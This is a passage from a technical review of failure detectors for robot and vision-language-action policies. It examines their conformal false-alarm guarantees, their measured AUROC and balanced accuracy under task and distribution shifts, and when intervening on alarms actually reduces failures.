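The same monitor also uses the outcomes to improve its score, by refitting the last layer of its network after each rollout with a penalty that keeps the layer close to its original weights. Refitting raised the average AUROC after a switch from 0.54 to 0.66 on the replayed real runs, and improved the ranking on four of five test suites in simulation. The false-alarm bound still holds while the score changes, because it requires only that scores stay between 0 and 1.

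Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply a similar update to the robot's decisions themselves. A setting λ determines how boldly the robot acts, such as how close it passes to pedestrians. After a decision with loss ℓ between 0 and 1, λ changes by γ(ε − ℓ), so the robot becomes more cautious after a loss above ε. They prove that the average loss over t decisions is at most

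ε + [(λ₁ − λₛ)/γ + K]/t,

where λ₁ is the initial setting. The proof assumes that some cautious setting λₛ exists at which the average loss falls to ε or less within K steps. With λ₁ − λₛ = 1, γ = 0.05 and K = 10, the extra term is 3 percentage points after 1,000 decisions. A detector can always stop missing failures by raising an alarm every time, but a drone flying too fast to brake may have no safe setting.

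A robot can sometimes get feedback without anyone labelling an outcome. Huang, Sharma and colleagues had a simulated car predict its distance to the nearest vehicle three steps ahead, then observe the true distance. The car switched to a cautious policy when the prediction, with an allowance for recent errors, indicated danger. They trained the policies and the predictor at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second, then allowed speeds of up to 50. Each drive ended at a collision or after 40 seconds. The faster policy alone lasted 13 seconds on average at 36 metres per second, while switching between policies lasted 35 seconds at 25 metres per second. The theorem limits how often the prediction errors exceed the allowance, but not how often the car collides.

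| Repair | Data from the new conditions | Outcome labels during use | What remains bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio weights | Unlabelled rollouts | Not if success rates under given conditions are unchanged | Average error rate, if the weights are right |
| Margin for a limited shift | None | None | Average error rate, if the shift stays within the limit |
| Online updates | Every success for false alarms, every failure for misses | Throughout | Share of errors over the long run |
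| New calibration | At least 19 successes or failures for a 5% bound | Until the threshold is set | Average error rate, while conditions stay the same |

### Calibrating on deliberate variations

A laboratory can also try to anticipate new conditions. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) builds on SAFE, which computes a failure score from a VLA's internal activations and sets a time-varying threshold from successes. *SAFECAST* adds irrelevant objects to the scene or rewords the instruction, runs the policy again, and includes the new rollouts in training and calibration. For the VLA π₀ in simulation, this increased the number of successes used for calibration from 45 to 98.

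They tested the detectors in simulation and on a real arm. The simulated tests used 2,406 rollouts per policy from LIBERO-Plus, which adds changes such as new camera positions and lighting to the LIBERO tasks. The tests on the real arm included new objects, clutter and other changes. Their main measure is F1, which combines the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct into one number between 0 and 1. The table gives averages over nine values of α from 10% to 90%, along with the F1 of a program that flags every rollout.

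| Policy and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Flag every rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π₀, real arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π₀-FAST, real arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings, but with π₀ on the real arm, both methods did worse than flagging everything. The averages are also of limited use to an operator, because five of the nine values of α they cover permit false alarms in at least half of all successes.

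At α = 5%, F1 for π₀ in simulation rose from 0.85 with SAFE to 0.91 with SAFECAST. Rajaprakash and colleagues report that nearly all their π₀ detectors caught practically every failure in simulation. If these two did as well, and 36% of runs failed, the F1 values imply false-alarm rates of about 20% for SAFE and 10% for SAFECAST. The variations would then have halved the false-alarm rate, but it would still be twice the nominal 5% limit.

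Calibrating on the varied rollouts gives a bound only for new successes from the same mixture of original and varied conditions. The bound does not cover LIBERO-Plus, which is a different mixture, and Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method does not restore exchangeability under arbitrary shifts. When they added changes in lighting, table texture and grammar, F1 was generally lower than with only extra objects and reworded instructions. Adding varied rollouts only to the calibration set can also make the detector miss more failures, because successes with high scores raise the threshold. This may be why doing so lowered F1 for OpenVLA from 0.86 to 0.81 at α = 5%.

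### Moving a threshold without changing it

For each of four LIBERO task suites, Lee and Har set a constant threshold from 50 successes, which limits the average false-alarm rate under familiar conditions to 3.9%. They then applied the thresholds unchanged to 12 sets of tasks from the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, which changes positions, surroundings or objects. The table shows the average results of their own score, the disagreement after weight changes, for each kind of task change.

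| Change | Policy success rate | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions | 27% | 0.84 | 74% |
| Surroundings | 60% | 0.84 | 73% |
| Object appearance | 86% | 0.92 | 81% |

Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether false alarms stayed below 5%. The guarantee covers only successes under familiar conditions, so it doesn't limit false alarms on LIBERO-PRO. All the figures in the table are measurements.

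Comparing AUROC with balanced accuracy shows whether a shift damaged the score's ranking or only the threshold. In one set with changed surroundings, a score based on distance from familiar observations had an AUROC of 0.95 but a balanced accuracy of only 68%. If the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most J at every threshold, the AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2. An AUROC of 0.95 therefore requires a J of at least 0.68, so some threshold had a balanced accuracy of at least 84%. Recalibrating on new successes might have recovered much of the loss. But when objects in the object-handling tasks moved, Lee and Har's own score had an AUROC of 0.64, which is too low for any threshold to make it a good detector.

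### When an alarm stops the rollout

Calibration rollouts run to the end, but in use the robot may stop at the first alarm. The original bounds still hold if "success" and "failure" mean what would have happened without the interruption, because stopping at an alarm doesn't affect anything recorded before it. However, nobody observes that outcome when the robot stops, so the rollouts collected in use are censored, and successes and failures are known only for those that never triggered an alarm.

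Recalibrating on such data lowers the threshold. Suppose the detector raises alarms in 5% of successes, and the laboratory recalibrates for 5% on a large set of observed successes. The new threshold also flags the highest-scoring 5% of the remaining 95%, so the true false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. After nine such recalibrations, it is about 40%. The observed failures are also misleading. All of them passed without an alarm, so the detector appears to miss every failure.

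The online update fails faster. It raises the threshold only when a rollout succeeds after an alarm, which never happens if the robot stops at every alarm. Each observed success therefore lowers the threshold slightly, until every rollout triggers an alarm. The experiments in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* avoid this because the monitor doesn't intervene and every recorded run continues to its end.

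Letting a random share of rollouts continue after an alarm makes it possible to estimate the false-alarm and miss rates. Suppose 1,000 rollouts would include 45 false alarms, 855 successes without an alarm, 70 detected failures and 30 missed ones. If the robot ignores a random fifth of its alarms, it observes on average 9 successes and 14 failures among the rollouts with alarms. Counting each of these five times recovers the original 45 and 70, which give a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 30%. Without this weighting, the estimates would be 1% and 68%. The weighted estimates are noisy, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points for the false-alarm rate.

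A simpler way to set a new conformal threshold is to choose at random, before each rollout, whether the robot will respond to alarms. The rollouts in which it ignores them are a representative sample of all rollouts, so the ordinary rank argument applies. If the robot ignores alarms in a tenth of its rollouts and 2% of rollouts would fail without intervention, collecting 19 failures takes about 9,500 rollouts on average.

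Ignoring an alarm is acceptable when the worst outcome is an object dropped on the floor, but it is unsafe, even with low probability, if the arm might hit someone, a drone might crash or a surgical tool might cut tissue. A laboratory could let the robot continue only after alarms it considers harmless, but it would then learn nothing about the dangerous ones. It could also ask an expert whether the stopped rollout would have failed, although this introduces label errors. Another option is to use the definition of Feldman and colleagues, who count a rollout as unsafe if a person would have stopped it.

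A simulator can continue the same rollout many times without harm. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved the complete state of the simulated robot and its policy every 8 or 10 steps. It then ran 128,340 continuations of 1,562 rollouts from these saved states, adding small random disturbances to the actions in some of them. In one test, 14 of 66 failed rollouts contained a moment from which the policy would probably have succeeded at least half the time if left to continue. Whether a rollout would have failed after an alarm can therefore depend on chance, even when the exact state is known.

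### Why good detection may not reduce failures

An alarm prevents a failure only if the response to it works, and the response can also spoil a rollout that was going well. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in language-model agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. When a second model predicted failure during the task, it either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent.

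Let p be the failure rate without interventions. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that become successes when interventions are switched on, and the disruption rate d is the share of successes that become failures. The success rate then changes by

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only if

p > d/(r + d).

With r = 0.4 and d = 0.1, the threshold failure rate is 0.1/(0.4 + 0.1), or 20%. If the agent fails 30% of the time, interventions save 12% of all tasks and spoil 7%, a gain of 5 percentage points. If it fails 10% of the time, they save 4% and spoil 9%, a loss of 5 points.

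The predictor in the study had an AUROC of 0.94, but on questions that require combining several facts, intervening based on its predictions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38% and left another's roughly unchanged at 70%. A third agent succeeded 57% of the time without interventions, 51% with interventions based on the predictor, and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random steps. Perfect prediction would have raised success by only 4 to 8 points. On simulated household tasks, where one agent failed about 94% of the time, the interventions raised its success rate by 2.8 points.

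Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring p, r and d in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. In their household pilot, the failure rate p was 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%. These values of r and d give a threshold of 82%, which p exceeded, and interventions did help in the full test. But with a success rate of 11%, each run of 50 tasks contains only about five successes from which to estimate d. Chance also affects r and d. An agent that acts randomly can fail once and succeed the next time without any intervention, and the comparison counts this as a recovery. The condition still gives the right sign for the net effect, since random recoveries and disruptions cancel on average.

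The condition follows from arithmetic, so it also holds for robots, but the measured values of r and d do not apply to them. Unlike a program, a robot can't always undo its last action, for example when it has dropped a glass. A laboratory also can't repeat a real rollout exactly, once with interventions and once without. It can instead assign interventions at random and compare success rates, but reliably distinguishing 85% from 90% takes about 680 rollouts in each group.

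If interventions follow only alarms, the share of successful rollouts they ruin (d) cannot exceed the false-alarm rate, and the share of failing rollouts they rescue (r) cannot exceed the detection rate. Suppose a detector has a 5% false-alarm rate and catches 70% of failures, and half of the caught failures recover, so r is 35%. If every false alarm ruins the rollout, d is 5%, and interventions raise the overall success rate only when the policy fails more than 12.5% of the time. If only one false alarm in ten ruins the rollout, d is 0.5% and that threshold drops to 1.4%. For a policy that fails 2% of the time, a response that ruins fewer rollouts may therefore help more than a better detector.

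Some failures can also no longer be prevented by the time the robot can respond. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried a scripted recovery in which the arm pauses, releases any object it holds, draws back and starts again. In 34 of the 66 failed rollouts, there was a saved moment from which recovering this way or carrying on had a good chance of success. In the other 32, neither had a good chance from any saved moment, so even a perfect alarm would probably not have prevented the failure.

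A robot can instead stop and start over. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves time, while a false alarm wastes a reset and a new attempt. If the detector catches a share D of failures, the false-alarm rate at which the two balance is

f* = [p/(1 − p)] × D × (time saved per detected failure) / (time lost per false alarm).

Suppose successes take 10 seconds, failures time out after 20 seconds, a reset takes 90 seconds and 10% of attempts fail. Without a detector, completing the task takes 22 seconds on average, including resets and repeats. A detector that recognised every failure at the start would save 20 seconds per failure. A false alarm at the start would add 90 + 22 − 10 = 102 seconds, so f* is (1/9) × 20/102, or about 2.2%. Even this detector would slow the robot down if it raised false alarms at its guaranteed limit of 5%.

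Using their own cost estimates, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that even an ideal detector would be worthwhile only with a false-alarm rate of at most 2.0% to 3.3%. None of the real monitors they tested showed a clear saving over never intervening, although most scored well on conventional measures of detection and timing. But all the failures in their study were time-outs, and the cost estimates cover only time and resets. If a failure can injure someone or break the robot, stopping early also prevents that harm, so a much higher false-alarm rate may be acceptable.

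## What current detectors prove and what they only measure

A published detector usually has a proven limit on one error rate and test results for everything else. The limit applies to future rollouts if conditions match those during calibration. The test results describe the rollouts the developers tried and only estimate how the detector would perform on others.

Detectors can compute very different scores. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes a failure score from only the policy's planned actions. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its planned actions. The table compares both with four detectors from earlier sections.

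| Detector | Data that train the score | Data that set the threshold | Error rate bounded | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, with conformal band | Successes | Successes | False alarms | 72% of failures detected, 16% false alarms |
| *SAFE* | Successes and failures | Successes on familiar tasks | False alarms | AUROC on new tasks: 0.78 in simulation, 0.64 on a real arm |
| *ActProbe* | Successes and failures | Successes | False alarms | AUROC 0.74 on new tasks, a quarter of the way through |
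| *Foresight* | Successes and failures | Successes | False alarms | Balanced accuracy of 94%, 80% and 78% on three benchmarks |
| *FailureSpot* | Automatic labels, plus human step labels for 15% of familiar-task rollouts | Successes on familiar tasks | None stated | AUROC on new tasks: 0.82, 0.83 and 0.50 for three VLAs |
| VLA-TuG | Successes and failures | Successes and failures | False alarms and late or missed detections | 58% detected early, 10% false alarms on familiar tasks |

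Five of the six detectors set their thresholds using only successful runs, although four of those five use scores trained partly on failures. SAFE set this pattern for vision-language-action models (VLAs).

### SAFE, trained on failures and calibrated on successes

SAFE uses the activations in the last layer of a VLA, just before the VLA turns them into actions. In SAFE's plot of these activations for the VLA π₀-FAST on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, failing rollouts of different tasks fall in the same region. A small network trained on failures from some tasks might therefore recognise failures on others.

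SAFE tests two such networks. SAFE-MLP gives each step a value between 0 and 1 and adds these values up over the rollout. SAFE-LSTM is a recurrent network whose score at each step also depends on the earlier steps. Both learn from outcome labels only, so every step of a failed rollout counts as failure during training. The table shows how well SAFE-MLP separated successful from failed rollouts, averaged over several random choices of new tasks.

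| Policy and setting | Tasks | Rollouts | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 10 | 500 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 10 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 10 | 500 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| π₀ (reimplemented), SimplerEnv | 8 | 800 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| π₀-FAST, real arm | 13 | 780 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

On new tasks in simulation, SAFE-MLP averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative, which measures distances between activations. On the real arm, the score lost most of its usefulness on new tasks. The activations of successes and failures did not form separate regions, perhaps because the 13 real tasks, from closing a door to unfolding a cloth, have little in common.

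The threshold in *SAFE* is a time-varying band calibrated on successful rollouts of familiar tasks. On LIBERO-10, seven of the ten tasks were familiar, and 140 of their 350 rollouts (40%) were held out of training. Depending on the policy, roughly 75 to 120 of these were successes, more than enough for a 5% bound on false alarms. *SAFE* correctly states the guarantee as a limit on false alarms per rollout.

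It then adds that a score outside the band indicates failure with "nominal confidence 1 − α". With α at 5%, a reader could take this to mean that 95% of alarms are correct. The band does not control the share of alarms that are correct, which was 61% in the hypothetical peg example with the same false-alarm rate.

The developers also used the 140 rollouts to choose the network's settings. For SAFE-MLP on OpenVLA, they compared 36 combinations and kept the one with the highest AUROC on those rollouts. Choosing this way favours settings under which the calibration successes happen to score low, so the threshold may be slightly too low for new successes, even on familiar tasks. The effect is probably small because they compared so few combinations.

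The change of tasks matters more, because SAFE is meant for tasks it has never seen and the theorem does not cover those. On new tasks, the bands kept false alarms close to the limit in two of the five settings, but false alarms exceeded it in the other three. None of the alternatives tested kept to the limit in all five settings either. SAFE keeps the bands as a principled way of choosing a threshold, which is reasonable, but on new tasks α adjusts the threshold without guaranteeing an error rate.

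A guarantee for new tasks is possible if the laboratory holds out whole tasks for calibration, and if those tasks and the next one are random draws from the same large collection. The laboratory takes one random success from each held-out task and ranks their peak scores. The peak score of a success on the next task is equally likely to fall at any rank among them, so a 5% bound on the false-alarm rate needs 19 held-out tasks, however many rollouts each has. SAFE's experiments on LIBERO-10 held out three tasks, which could not support a bound below 25%. False alarms would also cluster by task, since most successes on a task with unusually high scores would trigger one.

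### A threshold from simulation on a real humanoid

ActProbe needs no access to the policy's activations. Like STAC, it measures how far consecutive plans disagree, but it uses the single plan the policy already produces instead of sampling many. It also measures the overall size of the planned actions, because large corrections often precede a failure. A small recurrent network combines these two numbers with the elapsed time and the task instruction.

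The threshold is the score at the correct rank among the peak scores of successes. Six successes are enough for the default limit of 15%. Huang, Li and colleagues also used the calibration rollouts to decide when to stop training, so the same small reservation applies as for SAFE.

They then tried the detector on a Unitree G1-D, a two-armed humanoid. Both the policy, GR00T, and the detector had been trained on simulated household tasks with a different robot, and the threshold was set using only simulated successes. The humanoid had to put a yellow pear or a milk carton into a dish, 12 times each. The researchers ran the detectors on the recordings afterwards and counted a judgement as correct if the detector raised an alarm in a failure or no alarm in a success.

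| Detector | Correct, pear | Correct, milk carton |
|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| SAFE-MLP | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| STAC, single plan | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

Huang, Li and colleagues present this as successful transfer because ActProbe did best, but on each task it did no better than a program that always raises an alarm or one that never does, whichever is right more often. The first is right about every failure and the second about every success, so one of them must judge at least 6 of the 12 attempts correctly.

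The other two detectors both had low counts, and STAC was wrong in 23 of 24 attempts. Random alarms would be right about half the time. If nearly all attempts ended the same way, a threshold that is far too high or far too low would produce this result, even with a useful score. The counts combine false alarms and misses, so they don't show whether the 15% limit held. The theorem gives no reason to expect that it did, because simulated and real successes are not exchangeable.

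ActProbe can also be used during training, where a guarantee hardly matters because a false alarm only discards a practice attempt. Huang, Li and colleagues used it to end attempts that looked like failures while a policy was learning a task by trial and error in simulation. The policy reached the level of ordinary training with 2.9 times fewer simulation steps. Part of this saving came from also starting a new attempt as soon as one succeeded, instead of waiting for the time limit.

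### What the usual measures leave open

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. Suppose 10% of successes have higher peak scores than every failure, and the other 90% have lower scores than every failure. The AUROC is 0.90, but any threshold that limits false alarms to 5% of successes is higher than every failure's score, so the detector catches no failures.

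A detector can also achieve a high AUROC by identifying difficult tasks rather than signs of failure in the robot's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues list how often π₀-FAST succeeded in 50 attempts at each LIBERO-10 task. It put the cream cheese and the butter into the basket every time, but got both moka pots onto the stove only once. On these counts, a detector that ignored the rollout and used the task's failure rate as its score would have an AUROC of 0.86. On the same policy, the main version of Foresight reached 0.89 and SAFE-LSTM reached 0.91.

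The AUROC over all tasks can't rule out that these detectors only recognise tasks. Computing it separately within each task would test this. One of SAFE's results also suggests that its detector may be recognising tasks. With α at 15%, SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of π₀-FAST's failures on LIBERO-10 right after the first step, when the robot had hardly moved. Such an alarm is useful for deciding whether to start a task, but it is little evidence that an attempt already under way is going wrong.

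Elapsed time can also inflate results, because failures on LIBERO always run to the time limit. *SAFE* notes that a detector that only counted steps would separate successes from failures perfectly by the end. *SAFE* therefore cuts all rollouts of a task to the same length before computing the AUROC.

ActProbe receives the elapsed time as an input. Huang, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 over whole rollouts of OpenVLA on new LIBERO tasks, but only about 0.73 over the first quarter. If they measured the quarter by each rollout's own length, elapsed time helps separate failures from successes even in the first quarter, because a quarter of a failure lasts longer than a quarter of a success. *FailureSpot* also tested ActProbe on new LIBERO tasks with OpenVLA and reports an AUROC of 0.59 over the trajectory. That test used fewer training tasks, so the length of failures may explain only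 some of the difference between the two papers' results.

Results for the same detector can differ widely between papers. Three papers tested SAFE on π₀-FAST and LIBERO-10, with familiar tasks.

| Version | *SAFE* | *FailureSpot* | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The amount of training data does not explain the differences. SAFE's developers trained on 210 rollouts and *FailureSpot* on at most 90, but Zhang and colleagues had about 250 and still found SAFE-MLP close to chance. The settings, the rollouts and how their different lengths are handled presumably all contribute. A laboratory that installs one of these detectors therefore has to measure its detection rate again.

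Balanced accuracy depends on a particular threshold, so it is closer to what an operator will experience. It still hides how the errors divide between the two classes, and a time-varying threshold can exploit the length of a rollout even when the score does not. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a detector trained on π₀-FAST had an AUROC of only 0.64 on OpenVLA but a balanced accuracy of 90%. No constant threshold could achieve this. If a threshold detects a share D of failures and leaves a share N of successes without an alarm, then

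AUROC ≥ D × N,

because each of those failures scores higher than each of those successes. With an AUROC of 0.64, the average of D and N is at most 82%. The rest must come from the way the band changes over time. A likely explanation is that the band is low at late steps, which only failures reach, so that it works partly as a timer.

Mean detection time is intended to show whether alarms come early enough. *SAFE* expresses it as a share of the rollout's length and counts a missed failure as 100%. A detector that raises an alarm 10% of the way through the rollout in half of the failures and misses the other half therefore has the same mean, 55%, as one that catches every failure 55% of the way through.

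The detection rate in *SAFE* also includes alarms that come after the robot has dropped the object. To check for late alarms, developers often compare the mean alarm time with the mean failure onset, as *FailureSpot* does. Suppose half of the failures begin at 20% of the rollout and trigger an alarm at 50%, while the other half begin at 80% and trigger one at 30%. The mean alarm time is 40% and the mean onset is 50%, so the detector appears to give early warning, although half of its alarms are late. *SAFE* avoids this problem by also plotting the alarm and the onset for each rollout. However, its annotators marked onsets only in rollouts they knew had failed. A person watching live would not know this and might react later.

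### Calibrated probabilities and alarm errors

Some detectors output a probability of success or failure. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the policy succeeds or fails, so that about 30% of the cases given a 30% chance of failure do fail. Calibration is a different property from a guarantee about alarms.

If a policy fails 10% of the time, a program that always predicts a 10% chance of failure is perfectly calibrated. But an alarm that goes off only when the predicted chance reaches 50% would miss every failure.

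Calibration at each step doesn't limit false alarms either, because a rollout has many steps. Suppose 1,000 rollouts have 100 steps each, and 900 of them succeed. The detector reports a 50% chance of failure at one random step of every success and at nine random steps of every failure. At all other steps it reports 9.3%. At any given step, about 9 successes and 9 failures show the higher value, so it is calibrated. The lower value is too, since about 9.3% of the rollouts that show it fail. But if the alarm threshold is 50%, every rollout triggers an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 100% and only 10% of alarms are correct.

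The detector in this example ignores its own past. If it instead reported the true probability of failure given everything recorded so far, then at least half of the first alarms at 50% would be correct. False alarms could not outnumber detected failures, and so could not exceed 100 in 1,000 rollouts, or 11% of successes. In general, with failure prevalence p and an alarm threshold c,

false-alarm rate ≤ [(1 − c)/c] × [p/(1 − p)].

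No finite set of rollouts can prove that a network outputs the true probability of failure for every possible history. Even correct probabilities would not limit how many failures a detector misses, because the recordings may contain no sign of an approaching failure.

Training a detector for calibration does not necessarily improve how well it ranks rollouts. Huang, Li and colleagues tested versions of SAFE trained with temporal-difference calibration, which derives the training target at one step from predictions at later steps. Over the first quarter of rollouts on new tasks, these versions had an average AUROC of about 0.62, while ordinary SAFE reached 0.62 to 0.65. A laboratory that wants a bound on alarm errors can take the highest calibrated probability in each labelled rollout and rank these peaks, as it would with any other score.

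### Video judges, fixed rules and human supervisors

A vision-language model can judge from camera images whether a task is going well. It has general knowledge that a small network lacks, and it can often explain what went wrong. *FailureSpot* notes that such a model usually recognises a failure only once the consequences are visible, and that running a large model at every step takes a lot of computation. Other methods use vision-language models to predict failures before the robot acts, but they still require this computation.

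The judge's answers have no error bound unless someone calibrates them. A laboratory could run the judge on labelled successes and record the longest streak of "no progress" answers in each rollout. This length is a peak score, so a threshold set by ranking the lengths bounds false alarms as it does for other scores. If the judge instead gives a single yes-or-no answer per rollout and wrongly reports failure in 11% of successes, the only threshold that meets a 5% limit is one that never raises an alarm.

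Fixed rules work well for failures that engineers expect. *ProbeAct* (2026), a different method from ActProbe, estimates the positions of objects from a VLA's activations and checks whether an object moves with the gripper. If the gripper closes and rises while the object stays on the table, the grasp was empty, and the method corrects the robot's path. This rule also needs a threshold for how far apart the gripper and object may move, which a laboratory could set from successful grasps. The rule would not detect an arm that carries the right object to the wrong place.

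Human supervisors make both kinds of error too. A laboratory can estimate how often by showing them a random mixture of recorded successes and failures and noting when they would intervene. The test is worthless if "failure" is defined as a case where the same supervisor would have stopped the robot, because the miss rate is then zero by definition. The test must also resemble the job, because someone who watches 20 short videos, half of them showing failures, will probably be more alert than someone who has watched a reliable robot all afternoon.

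### Why developers stop at a false-alarm bound

The usual reasons for not bounding misses are that failures are scarce, dangerous to produce and too varied to sample. Scarcity is a good reason when a policy fails in 1% of attempts, but it does not apply to the experiments above. SAFE recorded 390 failures on the real arm. In simulation, it took its calibration successes from 140 rollouts per policy, which also contained failures that it could have used to set a second threshold.

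| Policy on LIBERO-10 | Failure prevalence | Failures among the 140 rollouts | Lowest average miss bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 46% | about 65 | 1.5% |
| π₀-FAST | 40% | about 56 | 1.8% |
| π₀ | 15% | about 21 | 4.5% |

The numbers are based on the assumption that the policies failed as often on the familiar tasks as on all ten. Even π₀ failed enough times for a 5% bound without additional rollouts.

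Danger is a better reason not to collect failures. Nobody should make a surgical robot cut tissue to collect data, or wait for 19 collisions with people. But most of the failures in these papers are missed grasps, dropped objects and time-outs, and collecting them takes little more than the time to reset the table. A guarantee covering only those failures would still be useful, provided that the developers said it excluded the dangerous ones.

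The variety of failures doesn't rule out a conformal bound, which needs a representative sample of failures but not an example of every kind. Developers who train a score on failures already assume, without checking, that their sample resembles future failures. Variety is a stronger objection for detectors meant for new tasks, because a policy may fail in new ways there. But successes also change on new tasks, and developers still state false-alarm bounds.

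Different VLAs fail in very different ways. *FailureSpot* found that π₀ often repeats an unsuccessful grasp, π₀-FAST swings the arm widely, and OpenVLA tends to stop moving. A network trained only on automatic labels, which treat large or inconsistent actions as signs of failure, had an average AUROC of about 0.36 on π₀'s trajectories, well below chance. The same labelling method gave 0.76 on π₀-FAST. A detector that works for one policy can therefore tend to give successes higher failure scores than failures on another, and only labelled failures can reveal this.

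Another possible reason, which the papers do not give, is that with current scores a strict miss bound would cause so many false alarms that the detector would look poor. On OpenVLA, SAFE-MLP had an AUROC of 0.73 on familiar tasks. By the inequality above, a threshold that catches 95% of failures then raises false alarms in at least 23% of successes. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, the figure is about 79%. An operator would want to know this before relying on the detector, but when a false-alarm bound is reported with a plot of detection rates, only readers who look closely at the plot will learn it.

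### Questions to ask about a guarantee

Zhang and colleagues write that, with Foresight's threshold, the probability of ever flagging a successful rollout is at most α. They set α to 2% for LIBERO-10.

The bound on the rate covers whole successful rollouts, even on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of simulated household tasks where successful rollouts average more than 8,000 steps.

In each round of testing, Zhang and colleagues set aside a third of the rollouts for testing and used an eighth of the rest to calibrate the threshold. Of 500 rollouts on LIBERO-10, that leaves about 42 for calibration, of which about 25 are successes. They set α to 2%, but bounding the false-alarm rate at 2% requires 49 successes. With 25, even a threshold set at the highest calibration score gives an average false-alarm rate of 1/26, or 3.8%. On ManiSkill-Long, a set of four longer tasks, α was also 2%, but there were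 only about 10 calibration successes, for which the lowest possible bound is 9%.

It also matters whether those rollouts were used for anything else. The world model's predictor was trained on all rollouts outside the test set, including the calibration rollouts, so the failure score may behave differently on them than on new ones. The band's mean also comes from the same successes that determine its width, which tends to make the threshold too low. With 10 rollouts, each one's distance from the mean of all ten is a tenth smaller than its distance from the mean of the other nine.

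A limit on false alarms should reflect what the operator can tolerate. Zhang and colleagues instead tried 15 values of the limit, α, between 2% and 90% and kept the one with the highest balanced accuracy. For the main version of Foresight, this was 2% on two benchmarks and 20% on BEHAVIOR-1K, where one success in five may therefore trigger a false alarm. Choosing α this way also requires labelled failures. If they computed that balanced accuracy on the test rollouts, the reported accuracy is somewhat too high.

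According to the paper, the guarantee depends on calibration matching deployment, and its tests show how much a detector's performance can vary on a new policy. A detector trained on rollouts of the VLA π₀.₅ had an AUROC of 0.94 on ACT, a smaller policy, but one trained on ACT reached only 0.56 on π₀.₅. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a detector that has seen only ACT may mistake π₀.₅'s recoveries for failures. For example, after failing to pick up a toy lion, π₀.₅ may pick up a banana and then return to the lion.

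Foresight's guarantee does not cover failures that pass without an alarm. But the 42 calibration rollouts on LIBERO-10 include about 16 failures. If those failures were kept out of all training, they would be enough to set a second threshold that bounds the average miss rate at 1/17, or about 6%.
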